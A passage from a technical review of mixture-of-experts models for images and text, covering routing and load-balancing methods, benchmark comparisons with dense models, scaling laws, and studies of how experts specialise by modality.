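Even a well-balanced router sometimes sends an expert too many tokens. Ordinary routing fills each expert in the order in which tokens appear in the batch, so an overloaded expert drops the tokens that come last. Riquelme and colleagues introduced batch priority routing, which first sorts all the tokens by their highest routing weight and then fills the experts in that order. They developed it partly to save computation. With small expert capacities, a trained V-MoE could skip most background patches and remain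 competitive with a dense model while processing only 15% to 30% of the tokens.

Priority routing was necessary for stable training in LIMoE. Zero-shot ImageNet accuracy was about 57% with priority routing, 37.6% with random order, 17.8% with image tokens first, and 0.1% with text tokens first. The last figure is chance level for 1,000 classes, although that run also used different entropy thresholds. The local loss gives text tokens high routing weights, so priority routing usually places them early, but in later layers it often places some image patches ahead of them.

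Priority routing also makes an image's processing depend on the rest of the batch. A patch that reaches its expert in one batch may not reach it in another that contains more patches with higher routing weights. Riquelme and colleagues caution that these weights mainly reflect how well a token matches an expert, rather than its importance for classifying the image.

VL-MoE's separate image and text pools each still need balancing. Shen and colleagues tested three penalties for the image pool in a small version of the model. The load loss alone made training unstable, while the average of the load and importance losses was the most stable. The third penalty, the z-loss, keeps the router's scores from growing large:

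z-loss = average over x of (log Σᵢ exp((Wx)ᵢ))²

The z-loss hurt VL-MoE's vision-language training. In LIMoE, however, the best model with the z-loss scored slightly higher than the best without it (56.2% against 55.8%), so a penalty's effect in one design does not reliably predict its effect in another. VL-MoE's text pool was stable with any of the penalties, and Shen and colleagues used the load loss there. Priority routing also helped stabilise VL-MoE.

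### Balancing in generative models

Current generative models usually apply one balancing penalty to all tokens together. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Relax Within, Balance Across*, examined how this affects image and text tokens separately. They split each feed-forward network of Qwen3-VL-4B, a dense model, into four experts, with two active per token, and fine-tuned the result with a Switch-style penalty. The experts that image tokens overused were almost exactly those that text tokens underused (correlation −0.949).

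Such opposite preferences can cancel out. Suppose that 80% of the tokens come from images, and that the router sends image tokens to four experts at rates of 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%, and text tokens at rates of 5%, 5%, 45% and 45%. Each expert then handles exactly 25% of the total, so the penalty on the mixture has no imbalance to correct. If a larger image raises the image share to 95%, the loads become 28.75%, 28.75%, 21.25% and 21.25%, even though the router has not changed.

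Wu and colleagues derived a general rule for this effect. If each modality's preferences stay fixed, the squared imbalance R depends on the image share a as

R(a) = R(a*) + κ(a − a*)²

where a* is the share with the least imbalance and κ grows with the squared distance between the image and text preferences. In their model, changing only the image resolution altered the imbalance more than fivefold, and the rule predicted the measured values closely.

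The proposed remedy, ReBA, applies a separate penalty to each modality, weighted by that modality's share of the tokens, and counts every image equally however many patches it has. At the highest resolution, the imbalance was 0.351 with the ordinary penalty, and ReBA kept it below 0.115 at all five resolutions. A penalty modelled on LIMoE's entropy losses, which make each modality use enough experts but don't make both modalities use the same ones, helped much less. With four images per request, the imbalance was 0.328 with this penalty, 0.349 with the ordinary one and 0.124 with ReBA.

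Other researchers want experts to differ more by modality. *Long-Tailed Distribution-Aware Router For Mixture-of-Experts in Large Vision-Language Model* (2025) proposes applying the balancing penalty to text tokens but not to image tokens. The reasoning is that important kinds of image token are often rare, so spreading them evenly would leave each expert with too few to learn from.

In *Soft Modality-Guided Expert Specialization in MoE-VLMs*, Bo, Li and colleagues (2026) guide the experts more directly with a method called SMoES. At each layer, it scores how visual or textual each token's hidden state is, on a scale from 0 to 1. One version starts from the token's true modality and updates the score through attention, so a text token that attends strongly to an image becomes partly visual. Another compares the hidden state with running statistics for image and text tokens. SMoES then sorts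 the experts by their share of text tokens, divides them into eight groups, and rewards mutual information between a token's score and the group it uses. The usual load penalty applies only within each group.

SMoES improved on ordinary learned routing by an average of 0.9% on multimodal tasks and 4.2% on language-only tasks, across four mixture-of-experts language models and 16 benchmarks. It also places experts with similar preferences on the same device, which cut communication between devices by 56.1% and raised throughput by 12.3% in a test on two GPUs. Bo and colleagues found that soft scores worked better than fixed image and text labels in one of the models. With fixed labels, the experts separated the modalities almost completely, but the overall result was 0.3% below the baseline. Attention-based soft scores produced about half as much separation and a result 3.5% above the baseline.

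### What balancing contributes to a routing pattern

The balancing rule partly determines any routing pattern. When Mustafa and colleagues varied S, which sets the text threshold in LIMoE, the number of experts that handled text closely followed it. Yet zero-shot accuracy stayed between about 56% and 58% for every value of S from 9 to 32. The number of text experts in LIMoE therefore mostly reflects a training setting and is weak evidence of how many experts text requires.

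Experts' modality preferences are just as adjustable. Bo and colleagues measure them with an index that runs from 0, when image and text tokens are spread across the experts in the same proportions, to 1, when the two modalities share no experts. In one model, balancing experts within groups rather than across the whole layer raised the index from 0.177 to 0.357. The groups followed the experts' original order, and this version had no reward for separating the modalities.

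Wu and colleagues instead made the expert preferences for images and text more similar. Under the ordinary penalty, about 40% of text assignments, averaged across layers, would have to change experts for text to match the image pattern. Under ReBA, only about 7% would have to change, while the average task score barely changed, from 65.8 to 66.1. Both versions started from the same weights and trained on the same data, so this model did not need the large gap between image and text experts to perform well. However, it had only four experts per layer, made by splitting a dense model. Wu and colleagues also found large gaps in the released versions of Qwen3-VL and Qwen3.5, but they did not retrain those models to see whether the gaps could shrink without lowering performance.

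Comparing models that differ only in their balancing rule is thus a useful control for claims about specialisation. If an expert pool separates animals from vehicles under several rules, the separation is less likely to be a by-product of one of them. The rule can also affect more than the number of tokens per expert, since balancing provably suppresses directions that hidden states share. Researchers can also remove a learned bias from a trained model and observe what changes, as they have done with Kimi-VL. They can't remove a penalty this way, because its effects are already part of the router's weights.

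## How do these models perform on classification, inference, question answering and retrieval?

Developers add experts to get better performance from the same amount of computation. In most comparisons, models with experts score higher than dense models with the same number of active parameters. The advantage tends to shrink as models grow and is smaller in retrieval than in classification. It can disappear when the dense model has as many total parameters.

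### The tasks

In image classification, a model picks a label for a photograph, such as "beagle" from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Natural language inference uses only text. Given the premise "The dog slept until noon" and the hypothesis "The dog was awake at ten", the model decides whether the hypothesis is true, false or undetermined. The MNLI dataset contains 433,000 such pairs.

In visual question answering (VQA), the model answers a question about a photograph, such as "Is the dog asleep?" In NLVR2, a test of visual reasoning, the model receives two photographs and a sentence like "Each picture shows two dogs", and classifies the sentence as true or false. Text retrieval means finding the caption that belongs to an image, and image retrieval means finding the image that belongs to a caption. The usual score for retrieval, recall@1, is the percentage of searches in which a correct item ranks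 first.

Shen and colleagues fine-tuned VL-MoE separately for these tasks. For ImageNet they used only its image networks, and for MNLI only its text networks. For VQA, the model chooses its answer from the 3,129 most frequent ones. For NLVR2, it processes the sentence once with each photograph, and a small classifier then uses both results. For retrieval, it encodes images and captions separately, as VLMo does. The routers and experts stayed frozen during fine-tuning, so any specialisation among the experts came from pretraining.

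### VL-MoE against a dense model

To measure the effect of the experts, Shen and colleagues retrained the base version of BEiT-3 with the same data and number of steps as VL-MoE. BEiT-3 is dense apart from its fixed split by modality. Both models use 180 million parameters per token.

| Test | Dense BEiT-3 | VL-MoE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 83.2 | 84.5 | +1.3 |
| MNLI | 67.0 | 68.1 | +1.1 |
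| NLVR2, public test set | 85.76 | 86.77 | +1.0 |
| VQA, development test set | 76.21 | 78.23 | +2.0 |
| COCO text retrieval | 78.7 | 79.4 | +0.7 |
| COCO image retrieval | 60.3 | 61.2 | +0.9 |
| Flickr30K text retrieval | 95.3 | 96.1 | +0.8 |
| Flickr30K image retrieval | 83.8 | 84.9 | +1.1 |

VL-MoE leads on every test, but Shen and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars, so the variation between training runs is unknown. Some of the leads are small. The 1.3-point lead on ImageNet is about 650 of 50,000 images. COCO's standard test split has only 5,000 images, so the 0.7-point lead in text retrieval is about 35 images, and each model's score there has a sampling error of about 0.6 points.

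Other training choices can affect scores more than using experts does. VLMo-Base and the retrained BEiT-3 have the same active size and were both trained on 4 million images, but VLMo-Base scored 74.8 on COCO text retrieval, 3.9 points lower than BEiT-3. BEiT, a dense model trained only on images, reached 85.2% on ImageNet, higher than VL-MoE.

The largest gain is in VQA, which is surprising because VL-MoE's pretraining advantage was smallest on image-text pairs. Shen and colleagues suggest that this advantage was smaller because of the dense fusion networks and because the experts received tokens less evenly on pairs than on images or text alone.

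To achieve these gains, VL-MoE has to store 2 billion parameters, about 11 times as many as it applies to a token. Pretraining it also took up to 13% longer than pretraining the dense model, even with software optimised for experts.

### Text experts, image experts and the size of the pool

Shen and colleagues also trained four small 8-layer models to see whether the text experts or the image experts produced the gain. One model was dense, one had 32 text experts, one had 32 image experts, and one had 32 of each. The average in the last column also includes the NLVR2 development set.

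| Experts for | NLVR2 test | Flickr30K text retrieval | Flickr30K image retrieval | ImageNet | MNLI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (dense) | 68.21 | 80.4 | 61.7 | 67.2 | 54.3 | 66.5 |
| Text only | 72.73 | 83.2 | 64.7 | 67.8 | 58.3 | 69.9 |
| Images only | 72.23 | 82.9 | 64.5 | 69.2 | 55.2 | 69.2 |
| Text and images | 73.34 | 84.7 | 65.3 | 69.0 | 58.1 | 70.6 |

Experts help most in their own modality. Text experts raised MNLI scores by 4.0 points and ImageNet scores by 0.6, while image experts raised ImageNet scores by 2.0 and MNLI scores by 0.9. On tasks that combine images and text, either kind alone provides most of the gain from using both. Text experts improved the average by 3.4 points and image experts by 2.7, compared with 4.1 for both together. The two kinds therefore seem partly interchangeable on these tasks, as expected if the dense model mainly lacked capacity.

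The NLVR2 scores are averages of three runs, but Shen and colleagues don't report the spread. Using both kinds of expert raises the NLVR2 score by 5.1 points here, compared with 1.0 in the larger VL-MoE. The fine-tuning settings differ, but this is a first sign that experts help small models more.

Larger pools of experts also consistently improved VL-MoE. Mustafa and colleagues found the same for LIMoE when they increased the pool from 4 experts to 64 while still using one per token. ImageNet accuracy rose from 52.3% to 58.0%, and COCO image retrieval from 24.4 to 26.5. At first, each doubling added less than the one before, and going from 32 to 64 experts added only 0.7 points on ImageNet. Using more experts per token also helped, once the researchers had adapted the balancing losses and priority routing. ImageNet accuracy reached 61.0% with five experts per token, but this took more computation.

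### LIMoE on classification and retrieval

Mustafa and colleagues tested LIMoE zero-shot, having it match photographs to text labels, as CLIP does, without further training. They trained a dense model for each size of LIMoE. In the names below, the letter gives the size (small, base or large) and the number gives the patch width in pixels, so a lower number means more image tokens.

| Size | ImageNet, dense | ImageNet, LIMoE | COCO image retrieval, dense | COCO image retrieval, LIMoE |
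|---|---|---|---|---|
| S/32 | 44.4 | 57.9 | 18.2 | 25.0 |
| S/16 | 50.3 | 64.5 | 22.7 | 29.2 |
| B/32 | 58.8 | 67.5 | 27.4 | 31.0 |
| B/16 | 64.3 | 73.7 | 31.7 | 36.2 |
| L/32 | 68.1 | 74.6 | 34.6 | 37.2 |
| L/16 | 73.5 | 78.6 | 38.3 | 39.6 |

LIMoE's gain over the dense model on ImageNet falls from 13.5 points at the smallest size to 5.1 at the largest, partly because better models have fewer errors left to correct. LIMoE removes 24% of the dense model's errors at the smallest size and 19% at the largest. In retrieval, the share of errors it removes falls more sharply, from 8% to 2%.

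These dense models are one-tower models, which use a single transformer for both images and text, as LIMoE does. Two-tower models, such as CLIP, use a separate transformer for each. In a smaller test at size B/16, Mustafa and colleagues trained each type three times. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | ImageNet | COCO image retrieval | COCO text retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
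| Dense, one tower | 49.8 (49.2–50.4) | 23.7 (23.4–24.0) | 36.7 (34.6–38.9) |
| Dense, two towers | 54.7 (54.1–55.2) | 26.6 (26.2–27.1) | 41.3 (40.6–42.0) |
| LIMoE | 56.9 (56.7–57.2) | 25.6 (23.9–27.3) | 39.7 (37.1–42.2) |

LIMoE is clearly better than both dense models on ImageNet. In retrieval, its average is lower than the two-tower model's, but the intervals overlap. They are wide because each is based on only three runs, and one LIMoE run was weaker than the other two. The individual runs favour the two-tower model more clearly, because its worst run beat LIMoE's best in both directions. However, the two-tower model is twice as large as the one-tower model and uses twice as much compute, so its comparison with LIMoE is not at equal compute.

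The advantage also depends on whether one measures arithmetic operations or running time. Measured by operations, LIMoE is more efficient than the one-tower models at every size. But operation counts leave out some of the overhead of using experts, such as sending tokens between devices. When Mustafa and colleagues measured running time, LIMoE kept a clear lead in classification, but its retrieval gains were only just large enough to justify the extra time.

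The largest version, LIMoE-H/14, reached 84.1% on ImageNet. A comparable two-tower model scored 84.5% but applied 2.1 billion parameters per token, about three times as many as LIMoE-H/14. LIMoE-H/14 did less well on retrieval. It scored 39.8 on COCO image retrieval, almost the same as the smaller LIMoE-L/16, and 51.1 on text retrieval, where LIMoE-L/16 scored 55.7. A quarter of its training images had lists of class names as captions, which may have helped classification more than retrieval.

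### Recent image encoders

Until recently, vision encoders with experts classified images less accurately than the best dense ones. At base size, LIMoE scored 73.7% on ImageNet and a later sparse model, CLIP-UP, scored 76.9%, while the dense SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder (PE) reached 78.2% and 78.4%. Zhang and colleagues report 79.3% for MoE-ViE, which also uses experts. These models were trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using experts.

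Zhang and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison in which all models trained on 12.8 billion samples from the same public dataset. The conventional models have full-width experts. The retrieval score is the average of image-to-text and text-to-image results on COCO and Flickr30K.

| Size | Model | Active parameters | Stored parameters | ImageNet | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/32 | Dense | 0.1B | 0.1B | 67.5 | 58.4 |
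| B/32 | Conventional experts | 0.1B | 0.5B | 70.6 | 59.7 |
| B/32 | MoE-ViE | 0.1B | 0.5B | 72.9 | 61.4 |
| L/16 | Dense | 0.3B | 0.3B | 79.7 | 68.9 |
| L/16 | Conventional experts | 0.3B | 1.7B | 80.2 | 69.0 |
| L/16 | MoE-ViE | 0.3B | 1.7B | 80.7 | 69.3 |

As model size increases, MoE-ViE's gain over the dense model falls from 5.4 to 1.0 points on ImageNet and from 3.0 to 0.4 points in retrieval. On COCO text retrieval, the larger MoE-ViE and the dense model both score 63.8. Having fewer errors left to remove does not explain the decline, because MoE-ViE also removes a smaller share of the dense model's ImageNet errors, 17% at the smaller size but only 5% at the larger one.

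It is also unclear how much of MoE-ViE's lead over conventional experts comes from its narrower experts. The small conventional model's scores on all nine benchmarks are identical to those that Zhang and colleagues report in a separate test for a model with V-MoE's balancing penalties, so the comparison may reflect differences in balancing as well as expert width. In that separate test, replacing the penalties with a learned bias raised the ImageNet score from 70.6% to 72.5%, close to MoE-ViE's 72.9%.

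The largest encoder, MoE-ViE-H/14, uses 1.1 billion of its 3.5 billion parameters at a time. The largest PE model is dense and uses all 1.9 billion of its parameters. MoE-ViE scores slightly lower than PE, with 85.1% against 85.4% on ImageNet and 78.2 against 78.9 in retrieval. It processes a batch of 128 images in 545 milliseconds, compared with 709 for PE, but this requires special software that groups the experts' computations. With a simple implementation, MoE-ViE took 1,307 milliseconds, nearly twice as long as PE.

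Zhang and colleagues also connected the encoder to Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, and tested the combined model on questions about diagrams, charts and documents. The combined model averaged 75.2 on these tasks, while the best of five dense encoders averaged 69.8. None of the five was a dense version of MoE-ViE, so the 5.4-point lead could come from the experts, the data or the training method.

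### Models that write their answers

For generative models, Wang and colleagues compared MoIIE with a dense baseline trained on the same data and with a vanilla model, in which all tokens share one pool of experts. The table shows averages over benchmarks that cover general questions, reading text in images, factual knowledge and hallucination.

| Language model and training data | Dense | Vanilla experts | MoIIE |
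|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, 2 million samples | 57.1 | 57.2 | 57.9 |
| Phi-3-mini, 2.7 million samples | 58.8 | 59.1 | 60.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, 2 million samples | 59.4 | 59.4 | 60.6 |

Ordinary experts barely improved on the dense model. MoIIE did better, but the version based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 activates 11.3 billion parameters, so it does more computation per token than the dense model. All the experts began as copies of one network and had only one fine-tuning stage to become different. These results therefore apply mainly to small pools of upcycled experts, and models that train with experts from the start may benefit more.

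Qwen3-VL was released in both dense and sparse versions. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, the dense 32B model scores 89.5 on the English version of MMBench, a general question-answering benchmark, and the sparse 235B-A22B scores 88.8. On RealWorldQA, which asks about real-world scenes, the sparse model leads by 81.3 to 79.4. These scores are for the "thinking" versions, which reason at length before they answer. Without this reasoning, the sparse model still leads on RealWorldQA, but only by 79.2 to 79.0.

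Localisation results are similarly mixed. *Personalized Object Identification and Localization via In-Context Inference with Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests the same two sizes on finding a particular object in an image. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how well the predicted location overlaps with the true one. The sparse model did better in three of eight settings and worse in five, and no difference exceeded 0.024.

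The sparse model thus roughly matches a dense model that uses 45% more parameters per token but has less than a seventh as many in total. The comparison is loose because the models differ in more than sparsity. The Qwen team also trained its lighter models partly on the outputs of stronger ones, which may narrow differences within the family.

### How the advantage changes with scale

For *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues trained 457 models to study whether the advantage lasts as models grow, which single pairs of models can't show. Native models learn from images and text from the start, without a pretrained vision encoder or language model. The sparse models in the study had eight experts per layer, with one active for each token, and between 0.3 and 3.4 billion active parameters.

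At equal active parameters, the sparse models had a lower validation loss, meaning that they predicted held-out data better. The gap was largest for small models and gradually closed as the dense models grew. Shukor and colleagues approximate training compute as

C = 6ND

where N is the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. The loss of the best dense models falls roughly in proportion to C^−0.0492, and that of the best sparse models to C^−0.0474. The sparse models start lower but improve slightly more slowly.

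They also benefit more from extra data. With a larger compute budget, the best size and amount of data grow as follows:

- Dense: N ∝ C^0.526 and D ∝ C^0.473
- Sparse: N ∝ C^0.361 and D ∝ C^0.656

With ten times the compute, a dense model should have about 3.4 times as many parameters and train on 3.0 times as many tokens, while a sparse model should have 2.3 times as many active parameters and train on 4.5 times as many tokens. A comparison with too little data can therefore hide the benefit of experts. For example, when Shen and colleagues trained VL-MoE and a LIMoE-style model with a contrastive objective on their small collection of image-text pairs, both quickly overfitted.

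Shukor and colleagues also fine-tuned models of about 1.5 billion parameters on question answering and captioning. The sparse model averaged 48.2% on five question-answering benchmarks, compared with 47.6% for the dense one. Most of the gain came from TextVQA, a set of questions about text in images, where accuracy rose from 28.1% to 30.0%. The models scored the same on two benchmarks. On COCO captions, the sparse model scored 69.6 on CIDEr, a measure of similarity to human captions, while the dense model scored 72.0. So the sparse model's lower loss led to little improvement on these tasks.

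In the same study, learned routing outperformed experts with assigned modalities. The learned version had eight networks rather than two, so part of its lead may come from extra capacity.

In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied much larger pools of experts in models that generate both text and images. They kept 16 experts active and increased the total from 32 to 1,008, which reduced the active share from 50% to 1.6%. Text prediction and image generation both kept improving as the total grew. In a separate comparison with equal data and computation, using experts lowered text perplexity from 15.06 to 12.49 and raised a score for how well generated images match their prompts from 0.57 to 0.63.

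Tong and colleagues also found that the best balance between model size and training data differs for images and text. In dense models, the optimal number of training tokens grows with training compute C as C^0.53 for language and C^0.63 for vision. Because a single model has one size for both, any one training schedule suits the two less well as the model grows. In mixture-of-experts models, the exponents are 0.59 for language and 0.64 for vision, which halves the gap from 0.10 to 0.05.

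If a dense model grows from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters, its need for vision data rises 14 times as much as its need for language data. The exponents for sparse models give a factor of about 5 for the same growth in active parameters. Both figures extrapolate far beyond the models in the experiments.

At 10²¹ operations, the highest compute budget that Tong and colleagues report, the sparse model had a text perplexity of 12.3, compared with 13.3 for the dense model. Their generated images were almost equal in quality, scoring 39.2 and 39.3 on FID, which measures distance from real images. Experts seem to have helped mainly with language here, which fits the finding that language benefits more from extra parameters.

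### Matching parameters, compute or memory

The result of comparing a sparse model with a dense one depends on whether they are matched on active or total parameters. If their active parameters are equal, the sparse model stores more parameters overall, and if their totals are equal, the dense model does more computation for each token.

| What is roughly equal | Sparse model | Dense model | Result |
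|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters, 180 million | VL-MoE | BEiT-3, base | Sparse model 0.7 to 2.0 points ahead |
| Stored parameters, about 2 billion | VL-MoE | BEiT-3, largest | Dense model 6.0 points ahead on VQA and 5.8 on NLVR2 |
| Stored parameters, 35 and 27 billion | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Qwen3.6-27B | Same number of tasks solved, sparse model seven times faster |
| ImageNet accuracy, about 85% | MoE-ViE-H/14 | PE, largest | Sparse model needs 77% of the time and stores 1.8 times as many parameters |

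The comparison in the second row is unfair to VL-MoE, because the largest BEiT-3 trained on five times as many images for five times as many steps. The third row comes from *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026), which tested the models on text-based security work. Both models solved 4 of 12 difficult runs, with median times of 619 and 4,492 seconds. Twelve runs are too few to show that the models are equally capable, but the difference in speed is large.

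A model that needs less computation per token can still be the worse choice if it needs more memory. Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B uses about a third fewer parameters per token than the dense 32B model, but at two bytes per parameter it takes up 470 gigabytes, compared with 64 for the dense model. A company with many simultaneous users can spread that memory over many requests and reduce computation. Someone with one 80-gigabyte graphics card can fit only the dense model, unless they compress the larger one or move parts of it off the card.

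A sensible starting point for research on what experts contribute is to compare mixture-of-experts and dense models with equal active parameters and equal training data. This tests whether extra stored parameters help when the models use similar amounts of computation. Testing whether dividing the parameters into experts is better than using all of them for every token would require a different comparison, with a dense model of the same total size and training, which would need far more computation to run.

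### Benchmark scores and interpretability

Benchmarks measure a model's output, and very different routing can produce the same output. Suppose two experts in a layer have identical weights, as upcycled experts do at the start of training. The router could divide tokens between them by subject, by position or at random, and every benchmark score would stay the same as long as the router gave their outputs the same weight.

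LIMoE is a more realistic example. Mustafa and colleagues got almost the same ImageNet accuracy whether images and text shared one pool of experts or had separate pools. An expert can process both modalities only in the shared pool, but this difference can't be inferred from the accuracy scores.

A gain over a dense model is also weak evidence that a model's routing is interpretable, because the gain may come from the additional stored parameters. Shen and colleagues conclude that experts improve both performance and interpretability, but their benchmarks support only the claim about performance. For interpretability, they rely on examples of which image patches and words are sent to which experts.

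## Which inputs go to which experts?

In most of the models researchers have examined, many experts receive far more of one modality than of the other, and in later layers some experts mainly receive pictures of certain things. It's harder to tell whether routers sort pictures by what they show or only by how they look.

### Early routing pictures

Routing pictures like the VL-MoE examples began with V-MoE in 2021, and the V-MoE pictures are the most systematic. Riquelme and colleagues took a large V-MoE with 32 experts in each of 16 layers and fine-tuned it on ImageNet. They then averaged each expert's routing weight over all patches of all images in each of the 1,000 classes. In the last few expert layers, each expert had high weights for a small set of classes. The pattern was similar before fine-tuning.

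In the early layers, the choice of expert correlated with a patch's position in the image, not with classes. Riquelme and colleagues suggest that patches in similar positions often look alike, because corners tend to show background and the centre tends to show the main object.

Routing decisions are also less stable in early layers. The random noise that V-MoE adds to the router's scores changed about 15% of decisions in early layers, but only 2% to 3% in deeper ones. In early layers, a token's two selected experts had low and similar weights, whereas near the end of the network the first weight approached 1 and the second approached 0. Many of the expert selections listed for an early layer are therefore near-ties. The link between classes and experts is also a matter of degree, since most images used most of the experts in every layer for at least one patch.

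Riquelme and colleagues then tested whether the router's choices mattered. In a trained V-MoE with k = 2, they replaced one router at a time with a router that picked experts at random. Accuracy held up well at most layers but fell sharply when they replaced either of the last two routers. It also fell quickly when they replaced several routers in a row, starting from the lowest. Correct routing therefore matters most in the late layers, where routing correlates with image class. The test doesn't show what any single expert contributes, because it scrambles the assignments to all 32 experts in a layer at once.

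Mustafa and colleagues published image patches grouped by the LIMoE expert that received them. In layer 18 of LIMoE-H/14, different experts received patches of hands, eyes, textures, animals, food and doors. Mustafa and colleagues describe some image experts as handling simple features, such as colours and lines, and others more complex ones, such as faces and text.

The appendix to their paper explains that, for two smaller models with eight experts per layer, they show only some of the patches with the highest routing weights because each expert receives thousands. They also note that the data contain far more concepts than there are experts, so each expert has to handle many. Suppose an expert receives 1,000 patches, and only the 50 with the highest weights show eyes. A picture of its top 20 patches would show only eyes, although 95% of its input is something else.

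Token counts from these two models show a less clear pattern than the pictures do. On training data, most experts processed both images and text. On photographs and captions from COCO, which the models had not trained on, the load across experts became uneven, and some experts in one model received only text. Whether an expert counts as a text expert can therefore depend on the test data.

Mustafa and colleagues also sorted LIMoE-H/14's text tokens by part of speech. One expert in layer 14 received nouns, adjectives and some padding (filler tokens that bring short captions up to a standard length), but no verbs, prepositions or determiners. Other experts received mostly padding, and two experts in layers 6 and 31 received a bit of everything. The analysis is preliminary, partly because the tokenizer splits words into fragments that can go to different experts. Only three or four experts per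 layer handled text, in line with the threshold Mustafa and colleagues set in training.

Shen and colleagues found much the same in VL-MoE. Their figure covers layer 6, in the middle of the network, with images and captions from COCO. Some image experts received food and vegetables, others eyes, and others writing in photographs. Among the text experts, some received mostly padding and others nouns and adjectives. They use these examples to support their claim that experts improve interpretability.

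The pictures are weak support for that claim:

- Shen and colleagues chose the image examples. They don't report what share of the "eye expert's" patches show eyes, or what share of all eyes go to it.
- The figure covers a single layer. In LIMoE's early layers, an image token's expert in one layer was a poor guide to its expert in the next, so a label may not tell us much about a token's path.
- There is no control. Grouping the hidden states of a dense model into 32 clusters might also produce a cluster of eyes and another of food, in which case the router would add little to what the hidden states already reveal.
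- There is no intervention. Shen and colleagues did not remove the eye expert, or send eyes elsewhere, to see what changed.

Similar themes recur in two models with different training objectives, so the experts for food and eyes are less likely to be an accident of one training run. But both figures use COCO, and both groups of researchers looked through the patches for themes they could name.

### How strongly experts favour images or text

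Counting selections over a fixed sample avoids the problem of chosen examples. Marsili, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation*, ran 3,840 image patches and 3,840 text tokens through Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, Kimi-VL and Gemma 4. For each expert, they computed how much of its use came from each modality:

text share = text selections ÷ (text selections + image selections)

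Since the two samples are equally large, an expert with no preference has a text share of about 50%. In Qwen3-VL, where each token goes to 8 of 128 experts, each expert is selected an average of 240 times per modality. If tokens were independent, the text share of an expert with no preference would rarely fall outside 45% to 55% by chance.

The actual distribution is far wider and has two peaks. Of Qwen3-VL's 6,144 experts, 462 have a text share below 5%, and 433 have one between 60% and 65%. Image-leaning experts are more specialized than text-leaning ones. Many of them almost never receive text, while the typical text-leaning expert still gets 20% to 40% of its selections from images.

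The peaks are low, however. Each contains 7% to 8% of the experts, while a flat distribution would have 5% in every band of that width. Marsili and colleagues applied Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a distribution is from the closest one with a single peak. The distance was statistically significant (p < 0.001) but small, as the two cumulative distributions differed by at most 1.4 percentage points (a dip statistic of 0.0136). Qwen3-VL's experts therefore cover a broad range of preferences, with some clustering, and don't form two separate groups.

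Gemma 4 also has two peaks, with a somewhat larger distance of 0.0214. Most of Kimi-VL's experts are close to neutral. Marsili and colleagues suggest this is because Kimi-VL has only 64 experts per layer, half as many as the other two models. But Kimi-VL also has two shared experts and balances its load with a learned bias. Either could explain the result, and three models are too few to identify the cause.

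The preferences were stable when Marsili and colleagues changed the size of the images, but they may be less stable across types of text. The image patches came from collections of medical scans, flowers, charts and diagrams, and the text tokens came from separate text-only collections, such as exam questions, legal texts and mathematical word problems. None of the text tokens followed an image, whereas in ordinary use a question usually comes with one. In the lesion study by Ge and colleagues, which used image-question pairs, 16% of the same model's experts fell below the 5% line, about twice the 7.5% in this sample. The choice of inputs may explain part of the difference.

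A selection count also treats a token's eight experts as equally important. Marsili and colleagues found that the routing weight is spread over several experts. In all three models, the top expert's average weight was at most 0.5, and the lowest-ranked selected expert's was at least 0.05. The weights were more even for image tokens than for text tokens, so leaving out the lower-ranked experts would distort the counts more for images.

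### A specialisation score for a model that also generates images

Tong and colleagues measured modality preferences in a model that they had trained from scratch on text, images and video, with 256 experts per layer and k = 16. They ran held-out text and images through the trained model and computed each expert's selection rate for each modality:

R = times that tokens of the modality selected the expert ÷ (number of those tokens × k)

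This is the same correction for unequal token numbers that Ge and colleagues use. The specialisation score then compares the two rates:

S = (R_text − R_image) ÷ (R_text + R_image)

If an expert receives 0.9% of all text selections and 0.2% of all image selections, its score is (0.9 − 0.2) ÷ (0.9 + 0.2) = 0.64. A score of 1 means that the expert receives only text tokens, and −1 means that it receives only image tokens. Tong and colleagues call an expert a text expert if its score is above 0.5, a vision expert if it is below −0.5, and multimodal otherwise. An expert therefore counts as text or vision only if one percentage is more than three times the other.

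The score S converts to a text share of (S + 1) ÷ 2, so the cut-offs correspond to text shares of 75% and 25%. By this standard, the experts in Qwen3-VL's text-leaning peak, with text shares of 60% to 65%, would be multimodal. "Text expert" can therefore mean different things in different papers, even when the underlying counts are similar.

In Tong and colleagues' model, text experts greatly outnumber vision experts, although the balancing penalty encourages even use. Text experts dominate the early layers, and the later layers contain more vision and multimodal ones. Tong and colleagues interpret this as the model processing the modalities separately before combining them. They connect the surplus of text experts with their finding that language benefits more from extra parameters than vision does. That explanation is plausible, but counting experts doesn't measure how many tokens each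 one processes, and a few heavily used vision experts could process as many as a larger number of text experts.

The model creates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. The same experts process image tokens throughout, with little specialisation between the early, noisy steps and the late, detailed ones. Tong and colleagues tested this by dividing the noise levels into ten bins and calculating how much each expert's selection rate varied across them. The standard deviation was typically about 15% of the expert's average rate.

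Tong and colleagues also compared routing in two tasks, generating an image from a description and captioning an image. They computed the share of tokens each expert received in each task, then correlated the two sets of shares across the experts in each layer. The correlation was at least 0.90 in every layer. They conclude that the model uses shared vision experts to generate and understand images.

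In a model that separates images from text, the correlation across all experts can be high even if the two tasks use the vision experts in unrelated proportions. Suppose that three quarters of the experts receive no image tokens in either task. The rest, the vision experts, receive them at rates whose standard deviation is 25% of their average, and this variation is unrelated between the tasks. The correlation would still be about 0.92, because image tokens avoid the same experts in both tasks. The result therefore supports the claim that both tasks use the same broad set of experts, but showing that they use these experts in the same proportions would require a high correlation among the vision experts alone.

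### Subject matter in the hidden states

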